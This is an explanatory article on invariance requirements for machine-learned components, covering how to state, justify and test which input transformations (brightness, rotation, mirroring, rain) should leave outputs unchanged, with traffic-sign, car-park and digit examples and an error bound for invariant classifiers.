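# Deciding and Justifying Which Input Changes a Learned Component Should Ignore

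## What is an invariance requirement, and what does it claim?

An invariance requirement is a demand that a component's output stay the same, within a tolerance, when its input changes in a given way. Engineers write such requirements mostly for learned components, which get their behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's rules. Many of these components work on images, for example to find pedestrians in front of a car, sort photographs of skin by disease, or read handwritten digits. If a detector finds a pedestrian in a bright photograph, its users expect it to find her in a slightly darker version of the same photograph. An invariance requirement makes that expectation testable.

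For an ordinary program, a written specification covers such cases, at least in principle, but learned components usually lack one. Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, pointed out that learning patterns from the available training data makes these components useful for concepts that are hard to define, such as "pedestrian", but also makes their safety hard to assess.

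A transformation is a defined change to an input, such as lowering every pixel value in a photograph by 30% or turning the photograph by ten degrees. The label function maps each input to its correct answer, whether or not any model computes it. If the question is which animal a photograph shows, the label function maps a photograph of a cat to "cat". A function is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the transformation is applied to its input. The animal is still a cat after someone darkens the photograph by 30%, so the label function is invariant to that darkening. A function is equivariant to a transformation if its output changes in a known, matching way. For example, a program that marks which pixels belong to the cat should return a mask that turns by ten degrees when the photograph does.

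Data augmentation means adding transformed copies of training examples, usually with the original label. For example, a developer might add three darker copies of the cat photograph, all labelled "cat". A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it has to work, including places, equipment, users and kinds of input. For a camera above a car-park entrance, these include night, rain and headlights. The concept comes from automotive safety, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), and engineers still disagree on whether to describe the domain by outside conditions, such as weather, or by image properties, such as brightness. The choice matters for invariance because transformations act on images, while most knowledge of a site is about its weather, lamps and traffic.

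### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

Developers usually judge a learned component by its accuracy on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Held-out data have the same gaps as the training data. If every photograph comes from a bright day, two models can agree on all the held-out photographs but respond in opposite ways to a dark one, and the accuracy score will not show the difference.

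D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy was almost no help in predicting which copy would do best on the pixelated photographs. The spread also depended on the transformation, and for a strong change of brightness the standard deviation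 was only 0.3 points.

A mismatch between the training data and the test could explain all 50 copies failing alike, but not the variation between them. The training data left the response to pixelation open, and the seed determined it. The same happened with a change of camera. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some of that could be chance, since the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 and scores vary more on small test sets. But a statistical test that allowed for the sample sizes found that chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference in spread (one-sided *p* = 0.007).

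Later researchers have measured the phenomenon more precisely. One line of work studies the Rashomon set, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines as all models whose test error is within a small margin of a reference model's. Models in the set can still give different answers on individual inputs. Ambiguity is usually defined as the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), it reached about 50% in some settings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) considers medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

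In a recent speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech model six times with different seeds. Word error rates on held-out recordings from the training corpus differed by at most 0.04 points. On a different corpus they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best held-out score did worst. The result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the problem seen in 2020 persists. If it matters how a model responds to some change in the input, developers have to state the required response and test for it.

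### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Write *f* for the component, *f\** for the label function, *x* for an input and *t* for a transformation, so that *t*(*x*) is the transformed input. People who say that a component "should be invariant to brightness" may have any of these claims in mind:

- The label claim: the right answer does not change, *f\**(*t*(*x*)) = *f\**(*x*).
- The component claim: the component's output does not change, *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).
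- The occurrence claim: the transformed input *t*(*x*) can occur in operation.

An invariance requirement demands that the component claim be true, and the label claim is the reason for the demand. If the component gets an input *x* right, then *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*). If the label claim also holds, then *f\**(*t*(*x*)) = *f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*), so the component is right about *t*(*x*) exactly when *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). If the label claim is false, meeting the requirement forces the component to give the same answer to two inputs whose right answers differ, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

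The occurrence claim limits the requirement to inputs the component may receive in use. Turning a road photograph upside down does not change which vehicle it shows, so the label claim holds when the task is to identify the vehicle. But a camera fixed to a windscreen will never take an upside-down photograph, so a requirement that covers such photographs takes effort without making the car any safer.

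Researchers who build symmetry into neural networks use nearly the same division. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls a model's symmetry correct if transformed inputs stay within the domain and the true function has the same symmetry, incorrect if the true function breaks the symmetry for some transformed input within the domain, and extrinsic if transformed inputs fall outside the domain. According to the paper, incorrect symmetry always harms learning, while extrinsic symmetry may even help it. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) applies the definitions to each pair of input and transformation, because one model can have all three properties in different parts of its domain. For the same reason, the label claim needs checking input by input, since a 6 is still a 6 after a small tilt but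 becomes a 9 after a half turn.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two similar claims about a component. Prediction-preservation compares the component's answers before and after the change, while correctness-preservation compares its accuracy. The paper's worked example has three original photographs and six versions with altered brightness. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled a third of the originals and a third of the altered versions correctly, so it preserved correctness. But it kept its original answer on only five of the six altered versions, compared with three out of three for the mildest changes, so it failed prediction-preservation. Prediction-preservation takes much less work to test because, unlike correctness-preservation, it doesn't require correct labels for the test images.

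### Writing the requirement down

An invariance requirement must be specific enough that people can tell when a component has failed it. "Robust to lighting" is too vague for that. A usable requirement has six parts. The table fills them in, with made-up figures, for a camera above a car-park entrance whose component decides whether a vehicle is waiting in the marked bay.

| Part | What it settles | Car-park camera |
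|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Which inputs fall under the demand | Daytime frames from the entrance camera that show the whole bay |
| Transformation | What changes | Every pixel value multiplied by one factor *k* |
| Range | How far the change goes | *k* from 0.4 to 1 |
| Condition | What else has to be true | A person looking at the darkened frame can still tell whether a vehicle is there |
| Tolerated change in output | How far a single output may move | No change in the yes-or-no answer; at most 0.1 in the confidence score |
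| Required rate | How often the output has to stay within that tolerance | At least 995 of every 1,000 pairs of original and darkened frames |

The condition limits the requirement to input pairs for which the label claim holds. For example, a factor of 0.4 may be harmless for a white van at noon but make a black car in shadow invisible, in which case the pair does not count. Engineers most easily leave out the last two rows, the tolerance and the rate, although *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) calls for model requirements that state expected properties and acceptable tolerances. Without a tolerance, any change in the confidence score is a violation, and without a rate, a single violation is enough for the component to fail the requirement.

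The required rate can be relative instead of fixed. Hu and colleagues require the component, within the permitted range, to keep its answers at least as often as it does for barely altered images. They measured that range in experiments with about 2,000 participants in all. For frost, the limit was 0.91 on a scale of visible change from 0 to 1. Up to that point, frost did not significantly reduce how often people kept their answers.

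A component that answers "yes" to every frame would meet the car-park requirement. An invariance requirement therefore needs a second requirement that sets the accuracy on the undarkened frames.

### The requirement and the means of meeting it

Developers often name a method for making a component invariant instead of stating the requirement, as when a design document lists only "rotation augmentation." *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that augmentation changes the data distribution rather than the model. If the original images show only upright rectangles, rotation augmentation produces a training set with rectangles at every angle, and the hope is that the model learns to treat them alike. It may do so only in part. *SEIS* (2026) compared networks trained with and without shifted, rotated and stretched copies, and found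 that the deepest layer's invariance score was about 0.28 without the copies and about 0.41 with them. The score measures the network's internal representation, so the increase guarantees nothing about the output.

A symmetric architecture builds the invariance into the calculation. A network that averages its scores over the four quarter-turns of a picture returns the same result for all four, whatever its training data. Canonicalisation converts every input to one standard form first, such as by turning each picture upright. According to *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026), it works with any predictor and needs neither a special architecture nor more training compute, but the result is invariant only if the converting step turns a picture and its tilted copy to the same upright position.

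Each method makes a component ignore a change just as effectively when the label claim is false. An architecture that ignores mirroring will give the same answer for a "turn left" sign and a "turn right" sign. A developer who adds mirrored copies under the original label has assumed the label claim, probably without writing it down. Heyn, Mao and Weiss (2025) note in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that assumptions about the operating context often stay implicit in this way, for example in the selection of training data.

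### An assumption about the world

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has long distinguished what people want from what is true. "Deriving Specifications from Requirements" (Jackson and Zave, 1995) borrowed two terms from grammar for this distinction. Optative statements describe what the customer wants the machine to bring about. Indicative statements describe what is true of the machine's surroundings whatever the machine does, and observation could falsify them. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (Zave and Jackson, 1997) developed the scheme into a general framework that, by Zave's account, shows exactly how requirements, specifications and domain knowledge relate.

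Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The control software can lock the barrier and gets signals for coins and pushes, but it gets no signal when a visitor enters. So Jackson and Zave use two facts about the turnstile. Each push leads to one entry before the next push can happen, and hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between pushes. From these they derive a specification for the software: once the paid entries run out, lock the barrier in less than 760 milliseconds. If two visitors squeezed through on one push, or the damper wore out, people would get in without paying even though the software still met its specification.

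The usual shorthand is *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, which means that if the environment behaves as *E* describes and the machine satisfies the specification *S*, then the requirement *R* holds (*Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, 2021). At the car park, *R* is that the barrier opens for every waiting vehicle. *S* contains the component claim, along with accuracy on the original frames and a working barrier motor. *E* contains the label claim and the assumption that frames get no darker than the range allows. In Jackson and Zave's strict usage, the component claim is a specification because it concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs, but Hu and colleagues, like many engineers, call such a statement a requirement.

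The label claim is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. Suppose the operator also uses the same camera to switch on a lamp when the bay is too dark for drivers. Darkening a frame can now change the right answer from "off" to "on", even though the camera, the frames and the transformation are the same as before. A component that ignores brightness would still pass every test of *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), but it would leave the lamp off when the bay got dark.

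In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to a car that brakes for pedestrians. They searched a driving simulator for scenes in which the car failed to brake, and found some with bad weather and some with child pedestrians, who look small to the camera. Some failures occur within the conditions the designers accepted. Others, such as those in extreme fog, show that the operational domain was too broad. The remedy is to revise the implementation, the requirement or the assumption about the domain, depending on which is at fault. For the car-park camera, that means retraining the component, narrowing the range of *k*, or handing over to an attendant after sunset.

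Testing alone cannot settle which to revise, so engineers, and generally safety standards too, separate verification from validation. Verification checks that the component meets the requirement, and validation checks that the requirement is the right one. Validation depends heavily on domain knowledge. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study, found this for requirements of all kinds. In the car park, verification means darkening a thousand recorded frames and counting the answers that change, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Validation means recording frames at the entrance around dusk, measuring how dark they get, and asking people whether they can still see a vehicle in them.

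## How do engineers find the transformations that should not matter?

Before engineers can validate an invariance requirement, someone has to think of the transformation it covers. This was easy for the car-park camera, because evening darkness is a familiar change. The inputs to most components change in many more ways, and nobody has a complete list. Engineers collect candidates from sensor physics, domain experts, hazard checklists, causal models, the relations that software testers write, and recordings of the system in use.

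One example is a traffic-sign recogniser, a component in a car that receives a cropped camera image of a sign and has to name the sign.

### Physics and sensor geometry

Camera geometry determines many of the changes in the recogniser's input, often by a formula. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* appears *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,200, a sign 0.6 metres tall covers 36 pixels at 20 metres and 12 pixels at 60 metres. The range of scale in the requirement follows from the distances at which the car has to read the sign. The range of roll, or rotation in the image plane, can also be calculated. A road that slopes sideways by 6% tilts the car by about 3.4 degrees (the arctangent of 0.06), so an upright sign beside it appears rotated by that angle.

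Geometry also rules out some transformations. Moving a camera cannot turn the front of a flat sign into its mirror image. That takes a mirror or software that flips the picture.

Optics can't determine whether a change alters what an image means, though. It can predict how far a red border will shift towards brown at dusk, but not whether any other sign has a brown border. The formulas are also idealised. Halving the light halves the raw sensor values, but most cameras then apply a tone curve, so multiplying the finished picture by 0.5 only approximates what the camera would have recorded.

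### Asking people who know the domain

Knowledge of what the data mean usually comes from people. Heyn and colleagues held three workshops in 2022 in which two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers worked on a device that monitors electric motors. They wrote down five pieces of prior knowledge. One was that the temperature sensor sits outside the motor, so room temperature affects its reading. A data scientist could not have discovered this from recordings made in a single room.

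Experts tend to miss exceptions when asked general questions. An expert asked whether rain matters for reading a sign will probably say no, and may not think of the small plate under some speed limits that restricts them to wet roads. Engineers can find more of these exceptions by showing the expert pairs of inputs, one original and one altered, and asking whether the right answer is the same for both.

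Experts also know some places better than others. For *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had language models turn the traffic rules of Germany and California into tests for driving software, then asked three testing experts whether each test matched its rule. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.94 for California and 0.42 for Germany. Liang and colleagues suspect that translation problems and unfamiliar signs, such as the St Andrew's cross that marks railway crossings, lowered agreement for Germany.

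### Hazard checklists

A checklist relies less than interviews do on what people happen to remember. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) originated in the chemical industry in the early 1970s. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a team from several disciplines combines an item, one of its parameters and a guide word, and considers the resulting deviation. For example, "valve", "flow" and "too much" describe a valve that lets too much through. The paper expresses doubt that the method suits automated vehicles without changes, because the HAZOP standard has no guide words for their tasks.

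CV-HAZOP is a checklist of this type for computer vision, with 1,470 entries. Each entry combines a location, one of that location's parameters and a guide word for how the parameter deviates. The locations are the light sources, the medium that the light crosses, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. An engineer turns an entry into a transformation by working out how the deviation would change the picture. For example, if the location is the medium, the parameter is transparency and the guide word is "less", the air lets less light through, as in fog or haze. This lowers contrast, so the transformation pulls every pixel value towards a common grey. If the location is the camera and the parameter is its focus, the result is defocus blur, which Hu and colleagues match to entry 1018.

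Hu and colleagues used the checklist in the opposite direction, starting with transformations that existing software could already produce and looking for a matching entry for each. They first cut the checklist to 954 entries by dropping those about the algorithm, which change the software and not the image; those about the number of observers, which involve several cameras at once; and those about time, which a single altered image cannot show. They then took 50 transformations from two image libraries and found a match for 45, which they called safety-related. They kept the 31 that can vary continuously, because their method has to find how far a change can go. Several of the 31 matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

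The checklist removed only five of the 50 transformations. More were dropped because the method could not handle them or because they duplicated others. The eight that remained all alter colour, sharpness or noise, and none of them moves, turns or hides anything in the picture. A team that copied this list for a traffic-sign recogniser would leave out roll, changes of scale and occlusion. It would also have covered only eight of 954 entries, although many of the others probably lead to similar pictures.

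*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) considers using the whole checklist to measure test coverage, so that the test data must include every listed risk, but warns of a combinatorial explosion. The 954 entries form 454,581 pairs, without counting different strengths of each effect.

A checklist entry is a reason to believe that a change can occur and cause trouble. Engineers need other evidence that the change leaves the correct label the same, since fog, for example, can be thick enough to hide a sign. Hu and colleagues got this evidence by testing people on the altered images.

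### Causal models

A causal model describes which things influence which others. Engineers draw it as a directed acyclic graph, with a node for each variable, an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no loops. Heyn and colleagues introduced causal models to the Siemens engineers using the example of birdsong and temperature. Both rise in the morning because of sunrise, but neither causes the other. Sunrise is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. A model trained on morning recordings could learn to predict temperature from birdsong, and would fail wherever there are no birds.

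The workflow that Heyn and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Identify one cause-and-effect mechanism from the requirements and the experts' knowledge.
2. Add its variables and arrows to the graph.
3. Work out which variables the model needs in order to tell causal from non-causal connections, and write the result down as requirements.
4. Check that the graph has no loops and that sensors can measure the variables from step 3. If they cannot, change the system.

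Step 3 relies on d-separation, a rule for determining from the arrows alone which variables are independent once the values of certain others are fixed. For example, someone who knows whether the sun is up learns nothing more about the temperature from birdsong. The notation *X*₁ ⊥ *X*₂ | *Z* means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *Z*.

The Siemens device must raise an alarm when a motor's cooling system is abnormal. An earlier version detected only vibration, which a broken fan blade causes. The new version has a learned classifier that also receives the motor's surface temperature and magnetic flux. In the graph, a cooling fault heats the motor's core. This heat raises the surface temperature and changes the electrical resistance, which changes the flux. A broken blade causes vibration and can reduce airflow enough to cause a cooling fault. Room temperature affects the surface temperature,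 and a sudden change in room temperature can temporarily limit cooling without any fault.

They derived five requirements from this graph. One is that the training data must include mechanical faults that shake the motor but leave the cooling intact. Otherwise vibration and cooling faults might always occur together in the data, and the classifier could learn to raise the alarm for any vibration. Another is that the data must include cooling faults at different room temperatures.

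The graph also shows which readings a harmless change should affect. In it, flux is independent of room temperature given the state of the cooling, and vibration is independent of room temperature. So when the room warms up around a healthy motor, the surface temperature reading rises and the flux and vibration readings stay the same. An engineer can turn this pattern into a transformation by raising the surface temperature in a recording, leaving the other two readings alone, and requiring the same answer. If the engineer also changes the flux as overheating would, the recording describes a cooling fault, and the right answer changes. The graph doesn't give the size of the temperature rise, which has to come from physics or measurement.

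One of the tests that Heyn and colleagues draw from the graph has weaker support. They start from the condition that the classification is independent of room temperature given the three sensor readings, and propose triggering faults at various room temperatures to check that the probability of detection stays the same. But any classifier that sees only those three readings meets the condition, and room temperature can still change its answer by changing the surface reading. Engineers may reasonably want equal detection in warm and cool rooms, but they have to make it a separate requirement because it doesn't follow from the graph.

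In the simplest graph for traffic signs, the type of sign and the weather both influence the picture, and no arrow runs from the weather to the type of sign, so weather is a candidate for invariance. Electronic motorway signs are an exception, because operators lower the displayed limit when it rains. Rain then causes both the streaks in the picture and the lower limit, so a recogniser could learn to infer "80" from the streaks.

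A causal graph is only as reliable as the knowledge used to build it, and a missing arrow produces a false invariance. Engineers can check some of the graph's assumptions in operation. If vibration and room temperature are supposed to be independent, a monitor can track their correlation and raise an alarm when it grows. Heyn and colleagues admit that there is no accepted way to tell when a graph is complete enough. Their demonstration also ends with a list of requirements and doesn't show that a classifier built to them works better.

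### Metamorphic relations

Software testers came to the same problem because they often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. They can check such programs with a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for two or more related inputs should compare. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows the correct output for either input.

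The best-known early example in driving is a neural network that steers from camera images. Nobody can name the single correct steering angle for a frame, since good drivers differ slightly. But drawing rain over the frame does not move the road. So the tester writes a relation such as this one, with a made-up tolerance:

If *x′* is the frame *x* with simulated rain added, then |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ 3°.

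The "if" part of a relation specifies the transformation and its conditions, and the "then" part gives the claim about the component, with a tolerance. DeepTest tested steering networks this way. Liang and colleagues list it among the tools that rely on a small set of hand-written relations.

Rain should not change the steering angle if the angle depends only on where the road goes, but weather can change the correct speed. One relation from *AutoMT* replaces the weather with a dust storm and requires the car to slow down. A network that outputs both angle and speed therefore needs a separate relation for each output, even for the same change in weather.

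Metamorphic relations can also express equivariance. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) tests programs that locate a person's joints in a picture, and checks that the joints rotate by the same angle as the picture. *TigAug* (2025), on traffic light detection, has one relation for weather and camera effects, which should leave the detections unchanged, and another for changes to the traffic light itself.

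Relations for driving often hold only in certain situations. Liang and colleagues wrote theirs in the form "given" a type of road, "when" something changes, "then" the car should respond in a stated way. Their system derived from the German rule on speed limits the relation that adding a 50 km/h sign should make the car slow down. One expert strongly disagreed, because a car already driving at 40 km/h doesn't need to slow down. The system's relation for a green light was that the car should keep its current speed, which is wrong for a stationary car. To handle such cases, Liang and colleagues match each relation only to scenes that suit it, such as those where the car is above the posted limit.

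### How often are the proposed relations wrong?

Zheng and colleagues define a relation as a necessary property of the program's intended function, so a tester who writes one has already made the label claim. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that testers guess relations, mine them or crowdsource them, which leaves their validity uncertain. The paper's own field, mathematical optimisation, is a rare exception because its theory supplies relations with proofs, whereas nobody can prove that rain should not change a steering angle.

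Most proposed relations look sound to reviewers. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025), experts gave five relations that GPT-4 proposed for an automated parking system an average of 3.4 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.2 for the older GPT-3.5. In *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model inferred relations for buttons, menus and other interface components. Reviewers judged 88.6% of a sample of 420 usable, which leaves about 48 that were not, even though the system had already filtered out unsuitable ones. In *AutoMT*, the experts agreed with 93% of the ratings for Germany and 94% for California, but they judged whether a relation matched the traffic rule, which is easier than judging whether it holds in every scene.

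The figures drop when a program has to carry out the relations. Liang and colleagues checked whether each generated test kept the same road type, used a coherent relation, and showed the intended change in the edited picture. 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones passed. Nine relations written by human experts did no better overall, with 50% and 39% respectively. Most failures came from the image editor, which often did not make the intended change. The checks relied on language models, so the percentages are approximate.

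Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found the same weakness in text. They collected 191 published relations, ran 36 of them on three language models, and examined 967 violations by hand. In 62% of cases the language model had made a mistake. The rest were false alarms, most often because the transformation had changed the text too much or too little. For example, a relation about spelling mistakes turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile", which a reader could hardly be expected to understand. The examiners decided that the relation itself made no sense for its input in only one of the 967 cases. Reviewing a relation is therefore a weak guarantee, and engineers also have to look at the transformed inputs.

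Whether a change should matter also depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues illustrate a metamorphic relation with a program that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative, where changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. Cho and colleagues warn that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score. Both are right, because a numerical score can distinguish between two sentences that share the same label.

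Invalid pairs are also more common among the failures, which are the cases engineers study most closely. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a system that generates altered pictures to test image classifiers. Human judges found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen pictures kept their original label, but they accepted only 82.7% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose 20 of 1,000 altered pictures no longer match their original label, and the classifier rightly changes its answer on all 20 but makes mistakes on 80 valid pictures. Then 2% of all the pictures are invalid, but 20% of the apparent failures are.

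People can disagree with the relation even when nothing is wrong with the image. Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of driving scenes to 15 licensed drivers, whose judgement of whether the car had behaved reasonably matched the relation's result in 66% of cases. In one scene, the system added snow and the car kept its speed. This violated the relation, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough.

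Automatic filters help in ordinary software. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a language model to write tests from pairs of related functions, such as encrypting and decrypting. It then plants artificial faults in copies of the program and discards any test that passes more often on the faulty copies than on the original. Adding test inputs and filtering the tests this way halved the false alarms. The filter relies on the original program mostly working, which is in doubt for a newly trained recogniser.

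### Logs from operation

Recordings from cars in use show which changes occur together and how often, including some that nobody would have listed. They also provide pairs of inputs with the same right answer. For example, a camera may record 40 frames in a row as the car approaches a painted metal sign. The sign stays the same while its scale, blur, angle and lighting vary, so an engineer can compare the recogniser's answers across the frames without labelling anything.

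Logs are incomplete. If a change has not occurred in *n* independent trips, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trips without a snow-covered sign, such signs might still appear once in 1,000 trips. If all 3,000 trips took place in summer, they are not independent samples of the year, and the bound doesn't hold. Logs also don't contain the right answer for a frame in which the sign is unreadable, or any record of a sign the detector missed.

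### The traffic-sign recogniser

The table applies these sources to the recogniser, which names the sign. The signs are European unless otherwise noted, and the figures are illustrative.

| Transformation | Does the right answer stay the same? | Condition | Knowledge behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of up to 10° | Yes | Each arrow stays closer to its own direction than to that of any other sign | Slope of roads, leaning posts, camera mounting; sign catalogue |
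| Half turn | For some signs | The design looks the same upside down, like "no entry" | Sign catalogue; maintenance crews know that a loose sign can swing round on its last bolt |
| Mirror image | For some signs | The design is symmetric from left to right | Sign catalogue; geometry of cameras |
| Hue shift | Usually | The shift does not carry one meaningful colour into another, such as the yellow of permanent warnings into the orange of road works in the US | Sign catalogue; street lamps and the camera's colour correction |
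| Dimming | Yes | A person can still read the sign | Optics and sensor noise; tests with people |
| Rain | Yes | The drops leave the digits or symbol legible | Hazard checklist; causal model, which also reveals the exception for electronic signs |
| Smaller scale | Yes | Enough pixels remain to tell the sign from similar ones | Projection formula; logs of approaching cars |
| Partial occlusion | Depends on the part hidden | The visible part rules out every other sign | Sign catalogue; logs showing where branches and snow cover signs |

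Several of these verdicts depend on the exact task. Rain does not change a sign's name, but it changes the speed limit in force if a plate under the sign restricts the limit to wet roads. A roadside sign means the same when it appears smaller, but many lorries carry a small round sticker that looks like a speed limit sign and gives only the lorry's own maximum speed. In a cropped image, the sticker can look exactly like a distant sign, so the system needs information beyond the crop to exclude it, such as the object's position or true size.

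The percentage of a sign that is hidden is a poor condition for deciding which occlusions a component should ignore. A branch that covers the first digit of "130" hides only a small part of the sign but leaves a clear "30". Snow can cover every letter of a "stop" sign and still leave its eight-sided outline, which no other sign shares.

Mirroring a traffic sign has one of three effects, depending on the sign. "No entry", "give way" and "priority road" look the same in a mirror, so the right answer stays the same. "Turn left" becomes "turn right", "keep left" becomes "keep right", and the warning for a left-hand bend becomes the warning for a right-hand one. A speed limit of 30 turns into reversed digits that appear in no catalogue of signs, so asking for the right answer makes little sense. The roundabout sign is an unusual case because its arrows run anticlockwise in countries that drive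 on the right, and its mirror image is the sign used in Britain.

Other tasks can treat mirroring more simply. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) accepts it for a component that predicts where pedestrians will walk. The paper notes that mirroring a photograph could make the word "Slow" on the road unreadable, but this component takes a map of surface types and the person's past path as input. The predicted path flips along with the map.

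Mirroring leaves symmetric signs unchanged but swaps left and right in paired signs, so a single yes or no on whether the sign recogniser should ignore mirroring would be wrong for part of the catalogue. Engineers can write one relation that covers both kinds of sign. Let *m* be the mirror operation and *σ* a rule that swaps "left" and "right" in a sign's name and leaves the names of symmetric signs alone. Then *f\**(*m*(*x*)) = *σ*(*f\**(*x*)) for every sign whose mirror image is also in the catalogue. In a test, the recogniser should answer "no entry" for a flipped "no entry" sign and "turn right" for a flipped "turn left" sign.

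## Why can a digit be rotated a little but not all the way?

Rotation affects different digits in different ways, as turning or mirroring does with road signs. A 6 keeps its label only when tilted, while a 0 or an 8 also keeps its label after a half turn. Rotation is therefore a partial invariance for digits, because some keep their label at any angle and others only within a range.

### Orbits

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that a family of transformations can produce from it. If the family contains only the half turn and the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, the orbit of an upright 6 is that 6 and the same 6 upside down. If the family contains every rotation, the orbit contains the 6 at every angle. A perfectly symmetric 0 has only one picture in its half-turn orbit, because a half turn doesn't change it.

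A classifier that is invariant to the whole family gives one answer for the entire orbit. Whether that does harm depends on which pictures the orbit contains and what their right answers are. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes three cases. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that *x* occurs, and take an input with *p*(*x*) > 0. If *p*(*t*(*x*)) = 0, the pair of *x* and *t* is extrinsic. If *p*(*t*(*x*)) > 0, the pair is correct when *f\**(*t*(*x*)) = *f\**(*x*) and incorrect otherwise.

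When upright digits are rotated by a half turn, a 0 is a correct case, a 6 is an incorrect one because it becomes a 9, and a 4 is extrinsic because nobody writes an upside-down 4. The label claim and the occurrence claim, introduced earlier for requirements, both hold for the 0. The label claim fails for the 6, and the occurrence claim fails for the 4.

Whether a classifier should ignore a rotation depends on where the pictures come from as well as on their shapes. If a sorting machine accepts envelopes either way up, some 4s will be upside down, and the classifier should still label them 4. The 6 is harder, because a picture that looks like a 9 may be an upright 9 or an upside-down 6, and no classifier can always distinguish them from the picture alone. Billiard balls have no upright position, so their makers usually underline the 6 and the 9 to tell them apart.

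### The least error an invariant classifier can make

The one-answer rule leads directly to a lower bound on error. Take one orbit *O* and an invariant classifier *h* that answers *y* for every picture in it. The classifier is wrong about each picture in *O* whose right answer is not *y*. It loses least by choosing the label with the most probability in the orbit, which Wang and colleagues call the majority label, although it need not reach half. The unavoidable loss on the orbit is

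*k*(*O*) = the minimum over all labels *y* of Σ *p*(*z*), summed over the *z* in *O* with *f\**(*z*) ≠ *y*.

Summing *k*(*O*) over the orbits gives the bound error(*h*) ≥ Σ *k*(*O*). For a continuous family, such as all rotations, integrals replace the sums. The argument requires only that *h* give one answer per orbit, so more training data or a larger network cannot beat the bound. A classifier that gives the majority label on every orbit reaches it exactly. The group's 2022 version of the bound assumed that a transformed input is as likely as the original, but the newer proof does not need this assumption.

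Wang and colleagues illustrate the bound with four inputs and a transformation that swaps *x*₀ with *x*₁ and *x*₂ with *x*₃. The inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁ have different labels, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The inputs *x*₂ and *x*₃ share a label and have a combined probability of 0.3. An invariant classifier must give both inputs in an orbit the same label. On the orbit {*x*₀, *x*₁}, choosing the label of *x*₀ gives an error of 0.4, and choosing the label of *x*₁ gives an error of 0.3. On the orbit {*x*₂, *x*₃}, the classifier can get both inputs right. Its total error is therefore at least 0.3, whereas a classifier that may treat *x*₀ and *x*₁ differently can get all four right.

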